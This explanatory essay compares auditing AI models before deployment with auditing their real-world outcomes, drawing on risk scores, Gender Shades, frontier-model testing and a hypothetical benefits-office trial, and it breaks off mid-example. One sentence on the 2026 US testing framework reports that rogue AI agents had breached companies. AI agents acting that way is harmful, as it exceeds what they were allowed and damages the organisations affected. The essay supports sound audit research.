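# Auditing AI models before deployment versus auditing their real-world outcomes

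## What the two kinds of audit examine

An AI audit is a structured examination of a system against stated criteria. The auditor may be the company that built the system, a firm it hires, a regulator, or an outsider such as a university group or a newspaper. A pre-deployment audit tests how well the model performs, or how it behaves, before the system starts to affect real decisions or users. An outcome audit measures how the system's use affected people. Researchers and regulators disagree about which of the two deserves the effort, largely because they disagree about how much can go wrong when people use a model.

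### From score to outcome

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 60% of Americans live in places where judges can consult a risk score when deciding what to do with a defendant before trial. There are four steps from the model to the result. First, the model uses recorded facts about the defendant to produce a score, which estimates the chance that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. Second, the judge reads the score along with the rest of the file and decides whether to release the defendant, with or without conditions, set bail or order detention. Third, jail staff or a supervision officer carry out the decision, though an officer with too many cases may never call the defendant. The fourth step is the outcome for the defendant and other people, which includes whether the defendant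 misses a court date or commits a new crime, and whether someone who would have returned to court anyway spends three weeks in jail.

X is what the institution has on record about a person, R(X) is the risk given that record, D is the decision and Y is the outcome. The simplest decision rule uses a cut-off t, so that the institution steps in whenever the estimated risk exceeds t. Real decisions combine the estimated risk with human judgement. Liu and colleagues point out that the data behind most predictive models typically include X and Y but not D.

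A pre-deployment audit checks how accurately a model predicts. The auditor runs the model on past cases whose results are known and compares its scores with those results. An outcome audit examines what happens to people once the model is in use, which also depends on whether staff act on its predictions. In one large pilot that Liu and colleagues cite, researchers gave a random selection of caseworkers a tool that recommended employment programmes for jobseekers. The caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations, so a more accurate tool would have helped almost none of the jobseekers.

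With a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, the link between output and outcome is looser because the reader may do anything with the text the model returns, but the same division applies. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) use "outputs" to mean benchmark scores, refusal rates, fairness metrics and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Outcomes are the effects of deployment on people, institutions and environments over time. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) draw on a decade of audits by the Eticas Foundation. They add a middle stage, the working system that an institution builds around a model, and warn that even this "is not yet an impact".

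An outcome audit measures what happens because a system is used, so it has to separate the system's effect from what would have happened anyway. Suppose that 85% of released defendants appear in court after a county adopts a risk tool. The auditor can't judge the tool from that figure without knowing how many would have appeared without it. What would have happened to the same people without the system is called the counterfactual. Causal statistics gives each person two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the tool in use and Y(0) without it, and defines the tool's average effect as the mean of Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of the two occurs for any given person, so the auditor never observes the counterfactual and needs a substitute for it. The cleanest way to get one is a randomised trial, which assigns people or sites by chance to use the system or go without it.

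The comparison has to be with the decisions the office would have made without the model, which are seldom perfect. Liu and colleagues adopt the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for this. For example, a housing agency would rank applicants by priority categories, and a court would rely on the judge's discretion. A model's test score, whether mediocre or excellent, doesn't show whether the model would improve on those decisions.

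### When an audit happens and what it measures

The two kinds of audit can overlap, because "pre-deployment" describes when an audit happens and "outcome" describes what it measures. An auditor can measure a model or its outcomes either before or after deployment. In the table below, the example of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) comes from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), and the other examples come from Liu and colleagues.

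| | Auditors measure the model | Auditors measure what happened to people |
|---|---|---|
| Before general release | Held-out tests and other pre-release tests. UK and US government testers found safety problems in frontier models, and the developers addressed them before release. | Pilots and trials. A six-year randomised trial of data-driven advising at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. |
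| After release | Drift checks and re-tests. Outside researchers found that the widely used Epic sepsis model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital patients. | Outcome audits. An observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout suggested weak or no effects on students' success. |

For a held-out test, developers set some past cases aside before training. In *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, Basile, Villaschi and colleagues (2026) describe a common split of about 70% of the cases for training, 20% for tuning and 10% for a final test on unseen cases. Without that separation, a model that had only memorised its training cases would score very well. A harder version of the test uses cases from another hospital or a later period.

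Drift checks repeat the measurement once the system is in use, because the cases it handles then may differ from those in the test. Statisticians call this distribution shift. Referral routes change and treatments improve. Basile and colleagues warn that a model that predicts deaths accurately today may be obsolete in five years.

A drift check measures the model, even though it takes place after deployment. In a study of prediction models that guide medical treatment, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can keep performing well after deployment, by the usual statistics, while the decisions doctors base on it leave patients worse off. Much of post-deployment auditing would miss this harm. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) adopts six targets for such audits from a report by NIST, the US standards agency.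 Only one of them, large-scale impact, is directly about outcomes. The other five are whether the model still works, whether the infrastructure around it still works, how people use it, its safety and security, and its compliance with the law.

Pilots and trials do not fit the definitions neatly. A trial already affects real people, so strictly speaking it is a small deployment with a comparison group, but it can provide evidence about outcomes before general release. Someone who calls for checks before launch may want exactly this evidence, while someone who calls for monitoring after launch may be content with accuracy figures. They can argue about timing without noticing that they disagree about what to measure. The start of deployment is also open to dispute. Brundage and colleagues count a developer's own internal use as deployment, so a model may be deployed before any customer sees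 it.

Inconsistent use of "audit" and "outcome" adds to the confusion. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* reserves "audit" for a structured, independent assessment of a specific system, in use or nearly so, with documented findings. Elsewhere, as Vecchione, Barocas and Levy complained in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021), almost any empirical study of an algorithm can be called an audit. *The argument for holistic AI audits*, an article on the OECD's AI site, calls the bias audits that New York City requires of hiring tools "outcome audits" because they examine a system's outputs. An influential definition by Raji and Buolamwini, which Bandy quotes in *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), likewise uses "outcomes from a fixed algorithm" to mean what the algorithm returns. An outcome in the fuller sense would be whether the women a hiring tool recommends got jobs. The New York audits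 examine the tool's outputs, such as how often it recommends women, so they belong in the left-hand column of the table.

### Reading a test result

Once an institution fixes a cut-off, every case falls into one of the four cells of the confusion matrix. A true positive is a real case that the model flags, and a false negative is a real case that it misses. A false positive is a case it flags wrongly, and a true negative is one it rightly clears. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model gets right. The base rate is how common the predicted event is in the population the model scores, and it strongly affects how likely a flagged case is to be real.

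In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people in each of two populations take a test that correctly identifies 90% of true cases and 90% of non-cases.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 7% |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 450 | 63 |
| False negatives | 50 | 7 |
| False positives | 50 | 93 |
| True negatives | 450 | 837 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of flags that are right | 90% | 40% |

The same test is equally accurate in both populations. But the second has so many more people who could be wrongly flagged that false positives outnumber true positives, and a caseworker who acts on every flag will be wrong six times in ten. A rule that cleared everyone in that population would be 93% accurate, better than the test, but would miss every true case.

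Partly for this reason, researchers often prefer a measure that needs no cut-off. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen true case a higher score than a randomly chosen other case. It is 0.5 for a model that guesses and 1 for a model that ranks perfectly. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The model's AUC was 0.91 on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

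They then point out that dividing all the model's probabilities by 100 would leave the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would be advised against advanced surgery. The altered model would have lost its calibration, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated model gives patients a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 of them turn out to have the disease.

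Neither property determines where the cut-off should go. Clinicians often use 10% for this model, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one performed on a patient with a malignant tumour. Doctors from several countries put the reasonable range at 5% to 40%. Choosing a cut-off is a judgement about harms, and Van Calster and colleagues argue that good statistical performance alone does not justify using a model.

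A model can have a high AUC even when most of its alerts are wrong. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report on an audit of a child-welfare model in Latin America that scores 3.9 million children for the risk that the state will separate them from their families. Its developers reported an AUC of 0.94. About 3 in 1,000 children are separated. The model issues alerts for the top 5% of scores, which included 73% of the separated children. On those figures, it would issue 5,000 alerts per 100,000 children, and only about 220 of them, or 4 in 100, would be correct.

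Galdon Clavell and Magaard call the 0.94 misleading and say that the rarity of the event inflates it. Van Calster and colleagues reject that kind of criticism, and they are right about the mathematics, because the AUC compares pairs of one true case and one other case, so it doesn't depend on the base rate. Having many children at obviously low risk can raise the AUC because those pairs are easy to rank, but this effect comes from the mix of risk among the other children, not their number. In practice, though, the figure can still mislead. A caseworker who sets aside an unflagged child because the model is "94 percent accurate" has misread it, and Van Calster and colleagues themselves accept that no AUC, however high, makes a model useful by itself.

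### Where the dispute came from

People audited for discrimination before they audited algorithms. Vecchione and colleagues trace the practice to American civic groups that worked with researchers in the 1940s and 1950s to document the state of race relations. In the 1970s, the federal housing department paid for large studies that sent people to look for homes and compared how sellers and landlords treated them. Later researchers used written applications instead. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements with invented résumés, four to each employer, and found that Black applicants got markedly fewer callbacks than otherwise similar white ones.

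These studies measured real decisions by employers and landlords, so they came closer to measuring outcomes than most algorithm audits since. But they usually stopped before the final decision. Of more than 100 hiring audits in one later analysis, only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer. The rest used callbacks as a proxy and missed substantial further discrimination after that stage.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score American courts use to predict reoffending, had higher false positive rates for Black defendants. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated across groups, and people have argued ever since about which error rates matter. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, both sides were arguing about the properties of the scores. Whether defendants fared better or worse because courts used COMPAS is a separate question.

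Audits of algorithms multiplied after that. A 2021 review by Bandy covered 62 audits of public-facing systems, of which 21 focused mainly on discrimination and 29 on distortion, such as search results that favour certain news outlets. Lawmakers, including New York City's, began to require bias audits.

Tests of frontier models then drew attention back to the period before release. As of January 2026, outside assessments of these models were mostly one-off snapshots focused on what the model can do, according to Brundage and colleagues. Galdon Clavell and Magaard object that the government institutes set up for such work have no mandate to monitor systems already in use. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests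 for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). It had not released the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the small federal unit responsible for assessing new models had stopped publishing its research.

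## The case for auditing the model before deployment

Auditing a model before deployment can find faults before they hurt anyone. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) bases its case on this, observing that outside audits tend to come after a system has harmed its users, when it may be hard or impossible to trace a problem to its source. A company that audits earlier can still change the design or drop the project. Faults found early are also usually easier and cheaper to fix, as *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) points out. The argument is strongest when the harm can't be undone.

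### Control, leverage and delay

An auditor who tests a model controls the conditions. Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send their invented résumés to real employers, but an auditor of a résumé-screening model can change the name on a résumé, submit it again and compare the two scores. Because only the name has changed, any difference comes from the model, and others can repeat the test. If fewer women get jobs after an employer adopts the model, the cause could be the model, the recruiters or a change in who applied.

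Cen and Alur (2024) make this argument in detail in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They compare four things an auditor might see: the training data, the training procedure, the untrained model's structure and the finished model. An auditor can't infer enough from the first three, because developers can train very different models from the same data. They conclude that auditors need at least "black-box" access to the finished model, which lets them submit any input and see the output but not the workings. A company's human recruiters would be harder to audit this way, because the auditor would have to gather them all to judge invented applications, and they could hide their prejudices.

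At best, the results of such tests match how the system would behave in practice if the model is unchanged and receives the same inputs, and the auditor still has to guess which inputs will matter. Cen and Alur's claim that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to that behavior is therefore too strong.

An audit has more leverage before release, when the developer still wants permission to launch and a regulator, a customer or the company's own management can refuse it. After release, customers have built their work around the product and withdrawing it costs money. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test whose starting assumption works like a legal presumption, so whoever wants to overturn it must provide the evidence. Before launch, a regulator can presume that a system falls short until its developer shows otherwise. Once the system is on sale, the burden tends to fall on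 the people who say it harmed them. But someone has to use this leverage, and Vadlamani and colleagues describe companies that compete through rapid release cycles, which gives them a reason to hurry through the period before launch.

Outcome data also come late. The Georgia State advising trial took six years. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of "likes" when it ranked posts. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news, and the public learned of the problem from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur think an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify the weighting. That may be so, but the auditor would have seen only the number five, and would have had to suspect its effect on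 people's feeds to object to it.

### The internal audit, stage by stage

Raji and colleagues describe how a company could audit its own system before launch. They borrow from aerospace and medical devices, where makers document each design decision so that an inspector can retrace it. They illustrate the method with two fictional clients, one seeking a model to screen reports of child abuse and the other a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles.

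The first of the five stages is scoping. Auditors establish what the system is for, what similar systems have done elsewhere and whom it could harm. They have little contact with the system itself at this stage. They write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. They also bring in independent experts and members of the groups most at risk, because developers may not notice their own assumptions.

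In the mapping stage, auditors record who built each part and interview the engineers. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a standard safety engineering tool that lists the ways a system could fail and the consequences of each. For the abuse model, false positives could overwhelm staff and separate families that might have recovered, and a false negative could leave a child injured or dead. The photo booth could fail to respond to customers whose smiles the model doesn't recognize, including some autistic people.

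In the third step, artifact collection, auditors check that the documentation exists. The most important documents are a datasheet, which explains where the data came from, and a model card, which gives the model's intended use and its performance for different groups. If any documents are missing, the auditors can make the product team write them. The photo booth's datasheet would show that about 78% of the people in its training photographs were 45 or younger.

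The auditors don't test the model until the fourth stage, testing, when they start with the failures they ranked as most serious. They feed the abuse model varied family profiles to see whether it associates risk with race or poverty. They try to make the smile detector fail by giving it difficult images. They then grade each risk high, mid or low, based on how likely the failure is and how much damage it would do.

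In the last stage, reflection, the auditors compare the results with the company's stated principles and agree on fixes with the engineers. The photo booth might go ahead after retraining on more varied faces, with the automatic trigger switched off unless the customer opts in. The abuse model might stall, or the company might cancel it.

Much of this work examines how a model might affect people rather than how accurate it is. Raji and colleagues compare a model that passes ordinary quality checks to a power station that runs reliably while polluting its surroundings, and they warn auditors against treating metrics as ends in themselves. However, a social impact assessment written before launch is a forecast, since nobody has yet measured the model's effects.

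Internal auditors can see training data and question staff, which outsiders usually can't. But they work for the company they are auditing, and Raji and colleagues admit that an audit can turn into reputation management. Internal audits also don't establish how well a model must perform. If the model makes more errors for one group than another, for example, someone must still decide how close the error rates have to be.

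Both clients are fictional, so the examples show how an audit would run but can't show that it works. Kim and colleagues tried a related method on two real systems, a tool that tags documents for a large private firm and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They call the method "assurance" rather than audit because it covers the whole life of a system and aims at improvement. Outsiders interview everyone from managers to the people affected, then score the system against a table of good practices. The pilots and six interviews with experts gave early evidence that the method can find problems particular to each system. Kim and colleagues assume that a better process causes better outcomes, which they call a "widely accepted premise", and say that proving it would take long studies across several fields.

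### What auditors test

The usual test still uses held-out data or a public benchmark, which is a standard set of test cases. Vadlamani and colleagues call this the dominant way of evaluating AI. The auditor freezes the model, fixes the measure and the pass mark in advance, runs the cases and counts the errors.

A model's overall error rate can hide a high error rate for a small group, because it is an average weighted by the number of cases each group contributes. Suppose that one group supplies 5% of the cases, and the model gets 40% of them wrong but only 2% of everyone else's. The overall error rate is 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.9%, so the developer can truthfully advertise a model that is 96% accurate. Auditors therefore break the results down by group, and by combinations such as sex and skin colour together, because the separate figures for women and for darker-skinned people can hide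 a high error rate for darker-skinned women.

An audit also needs enough cases from each group. If a model's true error rate for a group is p and the auditor tests n people from that group, the measured rate will typically differ from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined a US government benchmark of 500 public figures and found that only 4.4%, or 22 people, were darker-skinned women. An error rate of 35% measured on 22 people is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 55%. With 270 people, the range shrinks to roughly 29% to 41%.

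In a stress test, the auditor creates extreme or hostile inputs to provoke rare but serious failures, rather than sampling typical cases. These inputs can include situations that have not yet arisen and so appear in no historical data. An outcome audit cannot examine such situations until they occur.

Language models need tests of both capability and behaviour. In a capability test, the auditor sets tasks with checkable answers, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, and records how many the model completes. In a behaviour test, the auditor observes how the model responds to a request it should refuse or an instruction that conflicts with an earlier one. Red-teaming is a stress test of behaviour, and Cen and Alur note that researchers still question how well it works. The auditor's access to the model also matters. With ordinary access, the auditor sees only replies. Some auditors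 may also see the probabilities behind each word or train the model further on their own data.

The same prompt can produce a different reply each time, so auditors run it many times. If a model never misbehaves in 1,000 independent attempts, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000. A product that receives a million such requests could still fail about 3,000 times.

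### Gender Shades and the repairs that followed

The best evidence that measuring a model's performance leads to fixes comes from face analysis. In 2017, Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold software that classified faces in photographs as male or female. None of the three documented how its software performed on existing benchmarks for this task.

Buolamwini and Gebru built their own test set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries that offered a wide range of skin types and many women members. A dermatologist assigned the definitive skin types on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as lighter and the rest as darker. They then ran the portraits through each product.

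Overall, the products classified 88% to 94% of faces correctly, but IBM's error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.3% for lighter-skinned men. The published rates imply that IBM's software got about 154 of the 1,270 faces wrong. About 94 of those were darker-skinned women, who made up only a fifth of the benchmark.

Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poor photographs could explain the gap, since the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than those from South Africa. They looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which were consistent in both and included many people of each skin type. Microsoft's software made no mistakes on the men or lighter-skinned women in this group, but misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women.

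The researchers sent their results to the companies in December 2017 and published them in February 2018. All three companies released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the others after about 190. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Error rate | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
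|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 0.0% | not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 0.0% | not tested | 6.6% |

The companies improved accuracy for the people their software served worst without sacrificing accuracy for others. Almost all the possible improvement was for that group, so helping them also lowered the overall error rate.

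The speed of the response suggests that the audit caused the repairs, and IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks because nobody had measured those two in 2017, so they may have been improving as well, from a worse start. The named companies may also have tuned their software to the benchmark. Buolamwini and Gebru had not given it to them, but the paper contained enough detail for a company to rebuild it.

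An audit's result can depend on who runs it. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its replica of the benchmark, against the 17.0% that Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, while Raji and Buolamwini counted all of them.

The audits examined models in products that were already on sale, so they were not pre-deployment audits. They also did not measure how wrong labels affected people. They support the claim that measuring a model can get it fixed, but they give weaker support to the argument from leverage, because the companies repaired products that customers were already using, under pressure from bad publicity. The audits do suggest that the companies could have found the fault before launch with a test set like the one two researchers assembled from photographs on parliamentary websites.

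### One benchmark, narrow fixes

Some of the same researchers then raised an objection. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested software from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company that no earlier audit had covered. They used photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each combination of sex and lighter or darker skin, and tested five tasks instead of one. The table shows the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy among the four groups on three of those tasks.

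| Gap in accuracy, percentage points | Male or female | Age, within eight years | Naming the celebrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 | 29.5 | 3.9 |
| Amazon | 0.5 | 29.1 | 6.7 |
| Clarifai | 19.1 | 11.2 | 10.5 |

Microsoft and Amazon had nearly closed the gap on the task that earlier audits had publicly measured. But their software was far worse at estimating age for darker-skinned women than for the group it served best. The researchers suggest that companies may fix only what auditors publicly measure.

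The figures do not quite prove this. Nobody had measured performance on the age task before, and it was the hardest task overall for all three products. The groups also differed in age, with lighter-skinned women averaging 32 and darker-skinned women 37, so part of the gap may have come from age. Encouragingly for auditors, the repairs to the male-or-female task, though narrow, held up on a new set of faces, which makes it less likely that the companies had merely fitted their software to the parliamentary portraits.

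More fundamentally, *Saving Face* argues that auditing a task can make the task look respectable. Software that sorts everyone into male and female can harm transgender people even when it works as designed, and face analysis failures had already locked transgender Uber drivers out of their accounts. The scoping stage of an internal audit is the place to ask whether anyone should sell the product, because a better benchmark score doesn't answer that question.

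The same researchers respond that audits should continue but that people should claim less for the results. They write that audits should "expose blind spots rather than validate performance". A bad score is a good reason to halt a launch, but passing an audit is not enough to justify one. When they wrote, several American bills proposed making such audits a condition for approving face recognition, the use they warn against. Their position seems right, and it barely weakens the case for pre-deployment auditing, since the argument from prevention depends only on audits being able to stop a bad model.

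Keeping test data secret partly solves the problem of narrow fixes. The celebrity photographs came from a public collection that any company could train on, so the researchers expected their benchmark to become obsolete. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST announced a platform that will grade models in selected areas on data exclusive to the platform. Exclusive data make it harder to train a model on the answers, but they don't help with tasks that the examiner leaves out.

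### Who argues for it now

Hardly any recent advocates of auditing before deployment think that a test before release is enough. Brundage and colleagues, who make the fullest recent case for outside audits of frontier developers, want auditors to return after every major release or serious incident and to monitor fast-changing parts of a system continuously. They object to companies "checking their own homework" and propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. The second, their near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more confidential information and lets them rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require audits when they buy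 AI. Governments would then have leverage as customers that they may lack as regulators.

Kim and colleagues also want outsiders involved from the first proposal through monitoring. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) called for verifiable evidence about AI systems instead of faith in the institutions behind them.

Much of the testing of frontier models is still voluntary, including the US government's tests of hacking ability, and this weakens the argument from leverage. OpenAI's safety policy, for example, provides for outside stress tests of its safeguards if the company decides that a release warrants them and if good testers are available. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded developers' published safety policies, noted that this "appears optional".

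## The case for auditing real-world outcomes

A court that adopts a risk score changes how its judges decide whom to jail. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that deploying a prediction system is a policy intervention, even if the buyer sees it as only a software purchase. They want researchers to evaluate it like any other policy, by measuring whether people are better off than they would have been under the old arrangements. They observe that developers already benchmark most such systems for accuracy, but that nobody is accountable for whether the systems do any good.

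### Prediction as a change of policy

A held-out test compares a prediction with a recorded outcome and leaves out the decision made in between. That omission does no harm when someone is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. They need only a good forecast, because an umbrella works on any wet day and carrying it doesn't change the weather. But a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know how the patient would fare with and without it, which a forecast of the patient's health can't show. Liu and colleagues use these two cases to separate problems that prediction can solve from problems that need evidence about causes.

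Public agencies often have to decide whom to help. Suppose an employment office has one place left on a training course. Let Y be 1 if a jobseeker is still out of work after a year and 0 otherwise. An office that goes by risk gives the place to the jobseeker with the highest E[Y(0) | X], the chance of long-term unemployment without the course, given the jobseeker's characteristics X. An office that wants the course to do the most good chooses the jobseeker with the largest expected reduction in that chance, E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X]. If the course would lower Ana's risk from 80% to 78% and Ben's from 50% to 20%, the office that goes by risk picks Ana. A more accurate risk model would make it more confident in that choice, even though the course would help Ben more.

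An American scheme required unemployed people with high risk scores to attend employment services. Its model was better than earlier models in other states at predicting how long people would draw benefits. But according to the evaluation that Liu and colleagues review, people with moderate scores gained the most from the services. To do more good, the scheme needed a different rule for choosing people, which a more accurate forecast would not have provided.

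Ranking by risk can still be the right choice. An agency may think it owes help to the worst-off first, and the effects of help are much harder to estimate than risks. Liu and colleagues accept both reasons but want agencies to state them. They also describe work in Los Angeles that predicts who will become homeless, so that the county can offer those people a sizeable cash benefit. If the money prevents homelessness for nearly everyone who receives it, the program's success depends mostly on how accurately the model identifies people at risk, which a test on held-out data can measure.

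In a blog post about *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems*, co-author Jessica Hullman says that much of the technical literature assumes the decision is well understood and the measurements are good. Once those are in place, producing a good model is the easy part. To address the harder parts, Liu and colleagues borrow the program logic model, a diagram that evaluators of social programmes use. It links inputs such as staff, data and money to activities such as interviews and decisions, then to short-term outcomes and finally to the policy's goals. A new predictive model changes one of the activities and uses some of the inputs.

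The VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that many American cities have used since 2013 to rank homeless people for housing, shows why audits should look beyond a tool's accuracy. A caseworker needs about an hour to complete it with each client, and many of the questions concern stigmatised parts of the client's life. The tool never received additional resources to support its use on that scale. Evaluators later found that it could understate how vulnerable some people were and that certain groups had worse outcomes, and its developer announced that cities should phase it out. An accuracy figure would not have included the staff time or the shortage of housing.

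Liu and colleagues want agencies to compare the full cost of a system with other uses of the money, such as helping more people. They cite Perdomo's theoretical finding that when resources are very scarce, adding to them usually does more good than targeting them better.

### What the office would do otherwise

The idea of the bureaucratic counterfactual comes from *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* (Johnson and Zhang, 2022). The paper examined waiting lists for American housing vouchers and formulas for school funding, and found that agencies mostly follow rules. Much research instead compares algorithms with human judgement, as though a caseworker would otherwise decide freely. To make the rules, officials choose which attributes earn priority, turn continuous measures such as income into categories, and rank the categories by hand. In housing, the resulting lists mix traditional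 ideas about who deserves help with a preference for local people and concern for the sick.

These rules can also do harm. A family that earns slightly more than the limit can lose its priority, however badly it needs a home. Johnson and Zhang say that researchers have neglected such harms and the potential of predictive algorithms to narrow inequalities. Even a mediocre model may do better than the rule it replaces, so an outcome audit can support using the algorithm.

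Other reforms can make it hard to isolate a model's effect. New Jersey's jail population fell after the state adopted a risk score, but the state was also moving away from money bail at the time.

### Fair scores and what happens to people

*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) criticises model testing more broadly. Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. On this view, fairness belongs to the whole decision-making system, which includes the organisation, its staff and the people they decide about, and treating it as a property of the algorithm is a category error.

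Hiring software is the main example. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let independent auditors check whether its product can predict who will do a job well. Some products score applicants on recorded video interviews, or on how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. One product, Retorio, gave the same interview a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses to the video.

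A hiring tool that chose applicants at random could pass a bias audit, because it would treat every group alike. Narayanan thinks it would still do harm by making people perform for a machine to get work. Employers mostly use these tools for jobs such as retail and call-centre work, so the indignity falls on people with low pay. Comparing men and women who apply for the same job can't reveal that burden on low-paid people.

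The hiring example is strong evidence that auditors measured the wrong thing, but weaker evidence that they measured it too early. An auditor could check a tool's validity before launch by scoring existing employees and comparing the scores with their job performance. Model audits are attractive because they allow controlled tests of a model, and the bookshelf experiment was such a test.

Kentucky's courts fit Narayanan's claim better. In 2011 a new law required judges to give more weight to a risk score and to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail unless they gave a reason not to. White defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Stevenson, whose study Narayanan quotes, attributes this to judges in mostly white rural counties relaxing their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Within a county, Black and white defendants gained about equally.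 Liu and colleagues describe a study by Albright that found a gap even after adjusting for differences between judges, with Black defendants gaining 25% less. The two studies disagree about the cause, but both trace the gap to how judges responded to the score, which testing the score alone could not have revealed.

Narayanan accepts that correcting or dropping an algorithm sometimes solves the problem, as when Amazon scrapped a gender-biased résumé screener, but finds few such cases. This is an informed impression, since Narayanan gives no count. Often the harm came from something that a bias audit doesn't cover, such as the lack of any way to appeal. In the Netherlands, a scandal over an automated system that accused people of welfare fraud brought down the cabinet.

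Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders (2024) make a similar complaint about New York City's hiring law in *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand*. The law's measure compares selection rates, so an employer who hires 50 of 100 male applicants and one of two female applicants passes without having to explain why only two women applied. They point out that in medicine, success in the laboratory is only a step towards trials on people. But their own method, developed at the auditing firm Eticas, compares a model's training data and decisions with the make-up of the population. This can show which groups are missing, but not what happened to anyone afterwards.

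### The steps of an outcome audit

In an outcome audit, the auditors name the affected groups and the outcomes that matter to them, choose a comparison, collect records and estimate the difference the system made. They also need to decide, preferably in advance, what result would lead the office to withdraw the system.

In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) focus on naming the outcomes to measure, a step they think most evaluators skip. Their example is a railway company that wants software to rank job applicants. They would start with questions people at the company already have, such as whether the tool saves time or creates more work, and who takes on new risks because of it. They would then turn each question into something observable and record whether the evidence could come from the model's outputs or only from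 watching the tool in use. Without this, they warn, a company may credit or blame the model for results that came from workloads or incentives.

In a hypothetical case, a county benefits office wants to catch overpayments. It currently requires extra documents from every self-employed claimant. A vendor offers a model that scores each claim's risk of overpayment. On held-out data, the model finds more overpayments than the current rule does with the same number of checks.

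The auditors first talk to claimants, caseworkers and managers. Managers care about overpayments. Claimants' groups say that honest people sometimes give up when the office asks for more documents, so the auditors decide to measure that as well.

The office compares the model with the existing rule because it would keep using that rule if it rejected the model. For six months, the office randomly assigns each new claim to the rule or the model, with 10,000 claims in each group.

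The auditors can't rely on the office's own records, because when a claimant stops replying, the file looks the same whether the person was cheating or just couldn't get the documents. The office may also count both cases as money saved. So the auditors re-examine every abandoned claim to check whether it was correct, without knowing which group it came from.

| | Existing rule | Model |
|---|---|---|
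| Claims | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Claims checked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overpayments found | 200 | 300 |
| Correct claims checked | 800 | 700 |
| Correct claims abandoned after a check | 80 | 210 |
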